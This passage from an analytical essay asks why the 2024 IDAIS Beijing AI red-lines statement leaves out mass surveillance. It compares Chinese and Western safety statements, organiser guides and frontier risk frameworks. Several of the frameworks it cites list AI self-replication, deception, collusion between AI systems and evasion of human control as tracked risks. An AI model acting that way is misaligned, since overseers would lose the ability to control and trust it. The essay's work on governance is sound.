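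They did not have to accuse anyone, however, because the article names no government that carries out pervasive surveillance. A Chinese reader is free to think of the American National Security Agency. The article lists surveillance as a danger, but its proposed remedies are more safety research and stricter government oversight of the companies that build the most capable systems. It does not propose banning surveillance, although most of its authors worked outside China.

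The article also counts somewhat against the subject explanation. Its title is about extreme risks, yet it mentions surveillance, so a focus on extreme risks does not automatically exclude the topic. Neither the article nor the Beijing list includes surveillance in the measures it recommends. This fits the narrower version of the subject explanation, in which an item also had to work as a limit on developers.

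The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms humans at almost every mental task, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and strong public support. The institute, a US non-profit, introduces the call with a paragraph of context that lists common worries. One is closely related to surveillance, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", but neither the paragraph nor the call mentions surveillance itself.

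Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed. The newsletter of the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, also names Yao and adds Zhang Peng of Z.ai, whose name it writes as "Peng Zhang". It is doubtful that they endorsed the remark about civil liberties. When the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, described the signed text in its newsletter, it quoted the call for a prohibition and left out the context. The call and its context differ much as the Global Call and its FAQ do, except that here the sensitive words appear directly above the text to be signed and are hard to miss.

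Company signatures on this statement don't suggest that Chinese firms are unusually reluctant to sign. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight AI companies, and the Chinese company Z.ai is the only one whose corporate leadership signed. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of their leaders did. The statement has no signatures from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud or the American companies Meta and xAI.

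The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is the earliest of these short texts and the least informative. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named the three as Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan and Yi Zeng, out of more than 370 signatories at the launch. The names are probably genuine, since the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The statement is unlikely to have been shaped around so few of its signatories, and its omission of surveillance hardly needs an explanation, because a one-sentence statement leaves out nearly everything.

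Other organisations have warned more directly. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, published a declaration that AI systems "are enabling mass surveillance" and asked for urgent action on human rights. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists civil liberties and privacy in its preamble among the things at risk from a race to replace people with machines. Both sentences are warnings rather than prohibitions, so someone could agree with either and still oppose a ban, for instance because they thought courts and warrants were a better remedy.

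### The same few people

The table below shows the mainland Chinese names that recur. A dash means that the person does not appear in the published lists and reports discussed above, though they may still have signed.

| | IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Global Call, 2025 | *Science* article, 2024 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
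| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Yi Zeng | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Huang Tiejun | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Zhang Peng | Yes | Company only | – | – | Yes |
| Xianyuan Zhan | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Gao Qiqi | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Does the text name surveillance as a danger? | No | Only in the FAQ | Yes | No | No, but the context names civil liberties |
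| Does the text call for a surveillance ban? | No | Only as an example in the FAQ | No | No | No |

The same few people account for many of the signatures. Yao has signed all five IDAIS statements, including the London one, as Tsinghua IIIS reported in June 2026. He, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan also sit on the steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on research priorities. Five of the committee's fourteen members come from Chinese organisations, and all of them took part in an individual capacity. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large international review of the evidence on AI risks.

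Organisers who want a Chinese name on a statement evidently tend to ask the same people, who are used to working with foreigners and have enough standing at home to sign safely. Their willingness to sign the Global Call is weak evidence of what the thousands of other AI researchers in China think. This hardly matters for the Beijing list, because these were the people whose signatures were at stake, but it matters more for claims about whether Chinese scientists in general would accept a surveillance ban.

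### Texts with the ban in the body

No prominent scientist from mainland China is known to have signed a text that bans mass surveillance in its signed body. The five people who signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call have come as close as anyone to doing so.

We would expect this result if a milder form of the signature explanation were true, in which Chinese scientists may tolerate a surveillance ban near a text they sign but refuse one in the text itself. But we would also expect it if nobody had ever asked them to sign a text with such a ban. Texts with a surveillance ban in the body are rare, and the clearest examples are the two open letters of 2021 on biometric surveillance, which were aimed at potential allies in civil society rather than computer scientists in Beijing. The missing signatures would be stronger evidence if an organiser had offered Yao, Xue or Zeng a short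 list of red lines that included surveillance and reported that they had turned it down.

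## What the organisers have said about scope and wording

No organiser of the scientists' dialogues has reported such a refusal. Nobody who attended the Beijing meeting seems to have said publicly whether mass surveillance came up there, or why the list leaves it out. That includes Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who founded the Safe AI Forum, and participants who often speak in public, such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Toby Ord and Xue Lan. One of them may have answered these questions in a Chinese-language interview that few people elsewhere have noticed.

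Some indirect testimony comes from a guide to running such meetings, which Heide co-wrote before the Beijing list existed, and from the Global Call organisers' explanation of how they chose their words.

### Advice written before the Beijing meeting

Guest and colleagues dated their guide 31 October 2023, more than four months before the scientists met in Beijing. Heide, the third author, was already involved in the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page on FAR.AI's website, Heide and McGurk helped to develop the Oxford dialogue, which the page lists under the same date as the guide. The guide is the closest thing available to a record of what an IDAIS organiser thought about scope when the series began. Nobody had yet criticised the Beijing list, so the guide was not written to defend an omission.

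They based their advice on their own knowledge of AI governance, two handbooks on track II diplomacy, and earlier meetings at which people from rival countries had tried to make a powerful technology safer. For the meetings, they chose the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons; the Asilomar conference of 1975, which produced safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA; and a series of AI ethics workshops, begun in 2019, for Eastern and Western participants.

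The authors acknowledged that this method has weaknesses. Their search for past cases was not systematic, and the handbooks are mainly about ending violent conflicts, often within a single country. Asilomar is a weak example of a meeting between rivals, since by their count only 5 of its 139 participants came from Soviet institutions. They also wrote that they had "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular". Their recommendations are informed guesses about what would work, and they told organisers to depart from the recommendations where the reasoning did not apply.

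The organisers recommended concentrating on catastrophic or existential risks from *alignment failures*, in which an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. They gave lack of time as the reason, writing in a footnote that participants could deal with each harm only superficially if every possible harm were in scope. They added that other risks also mattered and that other dialogues could take them up.

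Some of their other advice would also have kept surveillance off an agenda. They suggested that facilitators ask participants to set aside broader disagreements, such as those over the role of the United States and China and the relationship between them. They called this a difficult trade-off because those questions are important. They also favoured technical discussions, arguing that technical problems more often have a right answer that people can work towards together, while political disagreements tend to be intractable.

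The advice on neutrality comes closest to the signature explanation. Guest and colleagues wanted both countries to see the dialogues as unbiased, partly because people may stay away from a biased event if they disagree with the bias, worry about their reputations or can't get their employers' permission. An organiser who followed this advice might well have hesitated to propose a Beijing session on mass surveillance, even though a ban would apply to every country.

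The authors did not draw that conclusion themselves. Their guide mentions neither surveillance nor human rights, and ignorance can't be the reason. *Fynn Heide*, a profile on FAR.AI's website, shows that Heide had earlier studied Chinese data and technology policy at three organisations, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies. It is hard to work in that field without learning about state surveillance. Either the authors thought surveillance irrelevant to a guide about misaligned AI, or they preferred not to name it in a document that Chinese participants might read.

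Their remark that government ties may limit what Chinese participants can say is just as unspecific. They compared the situation to Pugwash, where Soviet participants had closer links to their government than American ones did, and said such ties might affect how others interpreted what Chinese participants said. They did not name any forbidden subjects or tell organisers to avoid them.

### Where the Beijing scientists departed from the advice

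The Beijing statement doesn't follow the guide closely enough for the guide to explain what is missing from it.

| Advice in the guide | The Beijing statement | Would the advice exclude surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to risks from alignment failures | Also covers people who use AI to make weapons | Yes |
| Don't focus on military applications, such as cyberattacks | Has a red line on cyberattacks | Only military surveillance |
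| Set aside broader disagreements about the United States and China | Takes up no dispute between the two countries | Possibly, if participants saw surveillance as one of those disagreements |
| Favour technical discussions, while leaving room for policy | Combines limits on AI systems with proposals for governments | Not entirely |

The guide treats misuse as a separate category of risk, outside its scope. The Beijing scientists nevertheless included misuse in their red line on weapons. They also adopted a line on cyberattacks, although the guide gives these as an example of a military application and warns that talk of national security encourages each side to think about winning. The scientists were evidently willing to go beyond a narrow scope for some dangers. Mass surveillance would have needed a similar exception, and the guide doesn't show whether anyone asked for one.

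Guest and colleagues wanted participants to have a sense of "co-creating" the result, and did not expect organisers to dictate it. They suggested handing a question to a smaller working group if the whole meeting deadlocked. If the Beijing organisers followed this advice, a participant who wanted a surveillance ban could have proposed one.

The guide's suggested topics support the subject explanation more than its general advice does. They include licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and registers of large computing clusters, as well as five measures from a survey of 51 experts, apparently all Western, 98% of whom agreed with each measure. All five are steps for AI companies, such as assessing risks and letting outsiders audit their models. Guest and colleagues thought it would be useful to find out whether Chinese experts agreed. So at least one organiser was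 already thinking mainly about developers, and had taken that agenda from Western experts, who were not trying to get Chinese signatures.

### Later advice on sensitive topics

People close to the dialogues have since written more about which subjects to avoid. In May 2024, less than two months after the Beijing meeting, Guest and Williams (2024) asked in *Topics for track IIs* what American and Chinese experts could discuss "without leaking sensitive information". By "sensitive" they meant secret rather than embarrassing, and they worried that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally disclose what their own side's systems could do.

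*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., January 2025) says in its summary that it sets aside topics "that would be deemed too sensitive", as well as topics linked to existing tensions between the two countries. The report is an earlier version of the study that left privacy out of its detailed analysis. Saad Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, so this is good evidence that at least one person there considers it normal to choose topics partly by what the two sides are willing to discuss.

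The summary is much weaker evidence about surveillance, because it doesn't name the topics that the team set aside. Taiwan or American controls on chip exports would fit the description equally well. Siddiqui and colleagues did not treat surveillance as a separate category in the later version.

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a September 2026 article, former American diplomat Jay Kimmel advises Washington and Beijing to begin with the most tractable risks. Kimmel writes that "the two sides will never agree" on issues like censorship, and that Washington should develop countermeasures instead of trying to negotiate.

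Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The highest combined ratings went to nuclear risk, help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on AI models, and risks from non-state actors. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. Kimmel is writing about talks between governments, which have more to lose than scientists do, and doesn't discuss IDAIS. But the article shows how an experienced negotiator can leave out a human-rights issue without any Chinese official having to object.

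Chinese institutions give similar advice. Tsinghua CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre, recommends that the two governments discuss shared risks rather than every aspect of AI governance, and calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In April 2026, the IDAIS scientists limited their London statement to the same kind of misuse. Advisers in both countries therefore recommend a subject that leaves out the two governments' own use of AI.

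Other Tsinghua researchers treated the state's own use of AI as something to cooperate on. Their article *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* (roughly, "What China and the US could discuss in their AI dialogue"), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has translated, proposes topics for the AI talks that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold. It describes the use of AI against crime and terrorism as one of the most fruitful areas for cooperation. Police surveillance is an obvious example of such a use. A red line against mass surveillance need not have ruled this cooperation out, since the police can watch a suspect without watching everyone, but it would have raised the awkward question of where to draw the line between targeted and mass surveillance.

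### What participants remember

Participants have said more about the mood of the meetings than about the drafting. According to Silicon UK, Ord found "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and its red lines at the Beijing meeting. If he is right, there was probably no serious dispute over surveillance, though participants could have agreed easily because they avoided divisive subjects. Ord limited his remark to AI safety and didn't describe any proposals that failed.

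The founders' comments after the Oxford dialogue were about companies and research. CHAI quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that governments and AI companies need to invest in safety research, and Bengio as saying that developers need to demonstrate safety before they train or deploy a system. Russell added that developers who could not do so should not be allowed to build or deploy anything, "Full stop." These quotations come from an announcement, and the organisers probably chose remarks that suited the statement. Still, the Western founders were talking about developers from the start, and these remarks don't read like a compromise.

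FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* gives the clearest account of how a statement came about. At the Venice meeting, the scientists worked on their text in the first half and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. Zhang said there that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a source when writing policy.

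Zhang's comment suggests that a scientist who wants Chinese officials to use a document has a reason to leave out anything that would make them disregard it, even if every colleague would happily sign the longer version. If this was the motive, the signature explanation, strictly understood, would be false, although the Chinese government would still be the reason for the omission. Zhang did not say that anyone had reasoned in this way. The same motive would apply to a scientist who wanted officials in Washington to use the document, since they might have been equally unhappy with a ban on surveillance.

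*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's list of participants, includes Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, so the organisers did not exclude human-rights figures altogether. Her account would be valuable because she would have noticed if others were avoiding the subject.

### The word that the Global Call's organisers avoided

The organisers of the Global Call have been more open about choosing wording that signatories would accept. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, who led the campaign, wrote after the launch that his team had hesitated for a long time over the word "extinction". They chose not to centre the message on it because most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign, and the campaign wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control,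 which advisers and early trials with signatories had suggested policymakers would find more concrete.

This shows that one well-known text on red lines was worded partly to win signatures. But the word at issue was "extinction", and the reluctant signatories were heads of state and organisations, not Chinese scientists. Three Chinese researchers had already signed a sentence about the risk of extinction in 2023. Chinese scientists may be less wary of "extinction" than heads of state are, and more wary of "surveillance".

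The organisers also kept language that they might have been expected to cut if they were trimming the text to suit Chinese signatories. The text lists "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers of AI, a phrase that Chinese officials often hear as a criticism of their own government. Prominent Chinese scientists and institutions signed anyway. Perhaps the phrase was vague enough to be harmless, but in that case drafters can mention human rights in vague terms and still keep Chinese signatures.

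Critics complained that the whole text was too vague. Segerie accepted that it could look evasive, but defended it as a first step, after which governments and experts would settle the red lines in negotiations he thought might be painful. He also said the FAQ made it fairly clear what people were signing up to. If it did, the signatures of Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng are stronger evidence that they would accept a surveillance ban than they would be with the short text alone.

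This is hard to accept in full. Segerie was answering a critic, and the FAQ has its own disclaimer about endorsing specific red lines. Campaign staff wrote the FAQ, with Arthur Grimonpont drafting the first version and several colleagues revising it. Organisers can show its examples to a critic who finds the call empty, and its disclaimer to a signatory who dislikes one of the examples.

### Red lines as the things everyone accepts

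Su Cizem worked on the campaign at the French Center for AI Safety and later at The Future Society. In *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Cizem says the campaign grew out of a different text. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the French team circulated a statement asking for the next summit to focus on safety again. Many prominent people had already signed it when the team began considering whether to ask for something bigger. After a couple of months of discussion, the team settled on red lines.

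Cizem describes a red line as "the least common denominator", something hardly anyone objects to. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expressed a similar idea at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to the transcript Concordia AI published, he called for consensus on red lines, which he described as risks that may be "intolerable to the international community".

This way of defining red lines makes the signature explanation harder to separate from the subject explanation. If a red line is something that everybody rejects, a practice that several powerful governments defend cannot be one, however harmful it is. A drafter who left out mass surveillance on these grounds could sincerely say that it was outside the subject, but it would be outside because some people would not have agreed to include it. The drafter might never have thought about China in particular, since other governments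 also defend large surveillance programmes.

Cizem also offers a more specific test, which is whether a risk crosses borders by its nature. Into AI Safety reports Cizem as saying that some risks do, such as some biological, nuclear and cyber risks and some cases of losing control of AI, while others can be left more to individual countries, depending on how they think about "certain human rights". Most of the Beijing list would easily count as cross-border risks, but a government's surveillance of its own population would seem to be a national matter.

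However, the campaign has not applied this test consistently. Its FAQ lists mass surveillance and social scoring among examples of limits that could win broad international consensus. Either the organisers think governments agree about surveillance more than is usually supposed, or they included an example that some of them would expect to lose in negotiations. Cizem was also speaking after the India summit of February 2026, when the campaign was trying to interest governments in specific rules, and its staff may have become more cautious since the launch. The interview is about the Global Call, so it isn't evidence that the IDAIS scientists used the same test two years earlier.

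### Why the organisers might stay silent

Segerie lost little by being frank. His readers cared about extinction and were disappointed not to see the word, and he embarrassed no signatory by admitting that politicians are cautious. An IDAIS organiser who gave a similar explanation for the missing surveillance ban would be saying publicly that Chinese colleagues could not speak freely. Those colleagues would face the consequences at home, and a Chinese institution might not answer the next invitation.

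American politics gives the organisers another reason for discretion. In the guide, Guest and colleagues recall that some people saw Pugwash as too friendly to communism and others saw it as too hostile, and that both groups avoided its ideas. Guest and colleagues worried that Americans who attended AI dialogues might likewise lose influence by appearing to deal with an adversary. An admission that the scientists had avoided surveillance for China's sake would give critics evidence for that charge.

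The organisers' silence would also make sense if the group spent two days on self-replication and weapons and never thought of surveillance, because they would then have no decision to explain. Under all three explanations, we would expect the organisers to say little. A denial would not help much either, because an organiser who had left surveillance out on purpose would have good reasons to deny it. An account that went against the speaker's interests would be more convincing, for example if a Western participant admitted dropping a proposal out of politeness, or a Chinese participant recalled making one.

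## Similar lists written without Chinese signatures at stake

The organisers may never explain why they left out mass surveillance. Another way to test whether they did it to secure Chinese signatures is to look at lists of catastrophic AI risks that were written without such signatures at stake.

### What Western companies count as intolerable

The nearest equivalents to the Beijing list are AI companies' *frontier safety policies*, in which a company names the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. A developer piloted the first policy that September, a month before the scientists' first meeting near Oxford. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies, none from a Chinese company.

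The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 spread the practice. Companies there pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Twenty organisations have signed the pledge, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy website. They include the Chinese developer Z.ai, although Siddiqui and colleagues note that China's government did not join the summit's intergovernmental statement. Z.ai's participation is very unlikely to have kept surveillance out, because each company could choose which risks to set thresholds for.

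The three leading Western developers had in any case chosen theirs already. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies in 2023, before the scientists met in Beijing, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The 2025 versions that METR compared cover these risks:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that can automate AI research.
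- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and systems that might undermine human control.

None of the three documents has a threshold for surveillance. The companies revise these documents often (Anthropic has since moved to a third version), so they have had chances to add one. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, but neither added surveillance.

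Other Western lists are similar. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works on threats from weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

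The European Union provides the best test, because it has written both a list of banned AI uses and a list of severe risks from models, and it needed no Chinese signatures for either. The AI Act bans social scoring and some uses of live biometric identification, so EU lawmakers were plainly willing to restrict surveillance. But the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and surveillance is not on the list.

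Anthropic draws a similar line, as its dispute with the US Department of War over domestic surveillance showed. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their firms to keep to Anthropic's limits, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. People at all three companies evidently object to mass surveillance, but they have not fought over it in the companies' catastrophic-risk thresholds. The subject explanation predicts this, especially in its narrower version, where an item must be both an extreme risk and something a developer can test for.

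However, companies that don't need Chinese signatures may still have commercial reasons to leave out surveillance. Governments buy AI, and a public threshold for surveillance would complicate sales to them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers flagged the industry's turn towards military uses as an emerging source of harm. The companies' silence therefore shows that surveillance can be left out without China's involvement, but it doesn't show that the companies considered only whether the subject belonged on their lists.

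METR (2025) wrote a sample policy for an imaginary developer, which has no Chinese partners or commercial interests. The policy's main risks are the four in the EU's Code. This is only modest support, because METR took most of the policy's content from the Code.

### A wider discussion in London

The Global Call's workshops, held in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and twice in France, included people with broader interests than those of AI companies. The campaign's list of six recurring concerns, which the organisers say "surfaced independently" at each workshop, does not include mass surveillance.

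The fullest record of any of these events is The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. It covers a closed session in London on 4 December 2025, part of a conference called the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. Seventy-six experts from sixteen countries took part, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. The session followed the Chatham House rule, and The Future Society names neither the participants nor their countries, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone from China attended.

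The Future Society's staff transcribed and anonymised the discussion, then sorted it into seven domains. Five of these contain the campaign's six concerns, because mass manipulation and children's safety share a heading. The other two are AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

Surveillance comes up under human rights. Some participants named predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public spaces as unacceptable risks, because these could help authorities "suppress dissent under the guise of public safety". The red line they discussed is narrower. It would forbid using AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. A city could put face recognition on every street without crossing the line, as long as it did not single people out on those grounds. The line is broader than a ban on mass surveillance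 in another respect, since it would protect a single dissident as well as a whole population.

Another proposal comes closer to covering mass surveillance. It would reject "intent-based justifications" for gathering data on whole populations, so a government could not defend a vast database by citing its good purpose. None of the four red lines under human rights mentions social scoring. The Future Society also cautions that the red lines in its report had "notable support" in the discussion groups but not full consensus.

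The two accounts are compatible if the campaign's six concerns are the ones that came up at every workshop. Human rights could have been prominent in London, at a conference about the rule of law, and absent in Singapore. Critical infrastructure also appears in the London report but is not among the six, even though the subject is unlikely to embarrass Chinese officials.

The claim that the six concerns surfaced independently is harder to accept. The London session was explicitly a continuation of the campaign, and all six concerns correspond to examples in the campaign's FAQ. Participants who knew the campaign would have had those examples in mind. But the FAQ also lists mass surveillance, which still did not make the common list. Other labels may cover some surveillance concerns. In London, for example, participants discussed profiling and algorithmic censorship under the heading of manipulation.

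The organisers seem to have used the London discussion to revise the FAQ. Its entry on children now calls for child-rights impact assessments and describes the harms as cumulative, both points that participants made in London. The entry on surveillance is still one sentence long and does not mention political profiling.

Some reasoning in the London report also resembles the signature explanation. Participants thought that non-democratic states limited the reach of "human rights-based red lines". When discussing loss of control, by contrast, they called coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line. A campaign that wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 could easily decide to lead with loss of control and leave human rights for later. The Future Society co-manages the campaign, so its staff knew of this difficulty, but nothing in the report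 suggests that they shortened the list because of it.

The people around the campaign do mention surveillance when they explain red lines in general. The explainer on the OECD site, which appeared after the launch, gives mass surveillance in public spaces as its first example of a forbidden use. Its first example of a forbidden behaviour is an AI agent tracking the neighbours' movements, even if its user asks it to for security. The explainer's stated aim is to protect the "survival, security, and liberty" of humankind, and surveillance is an obvious example to include when liberty is part of the aim.

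### Lists written in China

Chinese authors have also written lists of severe AI risks. The most developed is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face restrictions on further development or release. One of the red lines for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework's tests for this include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks from American researchers.

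Later versions cover similar risks. The laboratory's first set of test results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, but most entered the yellow zone for persuasion. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas. The framework has since reached version 2.0. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts that version's red lines for models that anyone can download. Those red lines cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.

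Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from fifteen developers around the world. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists the platform's four domains as cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. All these Chinese lists leave out surveillance, and they otherwise resemble Western company policies. The resemblance supports the subject explanation, because Chinese and Western authors writing for their own purposes arrived at much the same list as the scientists who had to agree on one in Beijing.

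Persuasion is the most political item in the Chinese frameworks. Governments of every kind fear that others will manipulate their population. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilise the public. A political item can therefore appear on a Chinese list of severe risks, at least when the state is a potential victim.

The subject explanation fits a broader Chinese-led list less well. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The report's co-leads include Yi Zeng, who signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It covers five areas of risk: crime and misuse, false information, failures of critical systems, long-term effects on society, and catastrophe.

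These areas extend far beyond catastrophe. The writers discuss jobs lost by young Koreans, a deepfake of an Irish presidential candidate, and pupils who did worse in mathematics exams after relying on an AI tutor. They mention privacy as something criminals may violate. They exclude military uses of AI and explain why. But none of the five areas includes government surveillance, although the list is broad enough to cover it, and they give no reason for its absence.

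The World Internet Conference report cites the Beijing statement, the Global Call and the explainer on the OECD site together when summarising other people's red lines, but it names only the five dangers in the Beijing statement. It omits mass surveillance, which two of the three sources give as an example. The omission may be innocent, since the sentence is about dangerous capabilities and also leaves out child abuse material and autonomous weapons. But the sentence would read the same if the writers had wanted to keep surveillance out of a Chinese report.

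The comparison so far looks like this:

| | Written mainly outside China | Written mainly in China |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks from advanced AI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's Code of Practice: no surveillance | The Shanghai framework and Concordia AI's platform: no surveillance |
| A wider range of harms | The EU AI Act, the Global Call's FAQ and the London report: some form of surveillance included | World Internet Conference: no surveillance |

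The Beijing statement belongs in the top row, where the lists omit surveillance regardless of who wrote them. Chinese involvement seems to matter only in the bottom row, where the chosen subject could easily include surveillance. That contrast depends on a single Chinese report with many foreign contributors. The campaign's six recurring concerns also don't fit the pattern well, because they omit surveillance even though they include children's safety and come mostly from events outside China.

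### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Perhaps the Beijing scientists chose their subject because the two countries already agreed on it. We can check this against Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of thirty Chinese and fourteen American policy and company documents from that period. The documents came from governments, AI companies and a few other bodies. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

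Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages. They labelled each one with categories adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each category, and settled disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most of the material showed agreement, moderate if there was some common understanding but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views. They did not formally measure how consistently the researchers labelled the passages.

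| Overlap | Categories of risk |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

Surveillance has no category of its own, and it doesn't fit under privacy because the team defined that risk as the "unauthorized use, disclosure or sharing" of personal information. States normally authorise their own surveillance programmes. The low score for privacy is therefore weak evidence of how the two countries would discuss surveillance. It may also be weak evidence of how they would discuss privacy, since the team acknowledges that, by focusing on AI documents, it left out related rules such as China's Personal Information Protection Law.

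The Beijing red lines mostly concern dangerous capabilities, where the overlap was only moderate. The team found some Chinese concern about self-replication and AI that evades human control, but far more discussion of both in the United States. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a draft but later removed the reference. Anyone choosing topics from these documents for easy agreement would have picked transparency and reliability instead.

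This counts against the idea that the scientists only chose a subject China was already comfortable with. They seem to have brought a Western research agenda to Beijing and found Chinese colleagues who shared it. But a topic can be easy to discuss because a government has said little about it. In early 2024, many Chinese officials had surveillance cameras to defend, but none had a self-replicating AI.

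The study has close ties to the scientists' dialogues, including Siddiqui's post at the Safe AI Forum. The authors thank Conor McGurk, the forum's co-founder, and Oliver Guest, the lead author of the guide for organisers, for comments on drafts. They found some of the Chinese documents through a Concordia AI report, and they suggest that future IDAIS meetings discuss how AI could help with safety work. The study is best read as advice from people close to the dialogues who looked for areas of agreement and reported the ones they found.

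### How independent the lists are

The people who wrote these lists all know one another to some extent, so the dozen lists that omit surveillance don't reflect a dozen independent decisions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's steering committee, for example, includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and all four IDAIS founders. Staff of The Future Society and Concordia AI helped write *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). At the Seoul summit, where companies made their pledge, Tse told the audience about the five red lines from Beijing.

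Some of them also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded CHAI, FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where two of Siddiqui's co-authors worked. Its grants have made it easier for researchers who think of AI risk in terms of pandemics and runaway machines to get paid, and those researchers then write the lists. The shared funding doesn't mean that anyone gave instructions about surveillance.

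The comparison would also miss a more indirect Chinese influence. People who want a worldwide agreement on AI safety have always known that it would need China, so over the years they may have learned to talk about dangers that every government fears and to leave oppression to human-rights groups. If so, a company in San Francisco that isn't seeking Chinese signatures could still leave surveillance off its list out of a habit that formed partly because of China.

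The dates are weak evidence against this. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first lists in 2023, for regulators, customers and their own staff, and had no obvious reason to consider Chinese opinion. The influence between the two countries that appears in the documents mostly runs from West to East, as when Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for biological risks with American benchmarks. But a habit of avoiding a subject leaves few traces in documents, so the lack of written evidence doesn't rule it out.

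## What Chinese scientists can say about surveillance

If the scientists in Beijing avoided surveillance out of caution, their other writings should show what they felt able to say about it. Yi Zeng, who signed both the Beijing list and the Global Call, had written about surveillance at some length five years earlier.

### Yi Zeng on facial recognition

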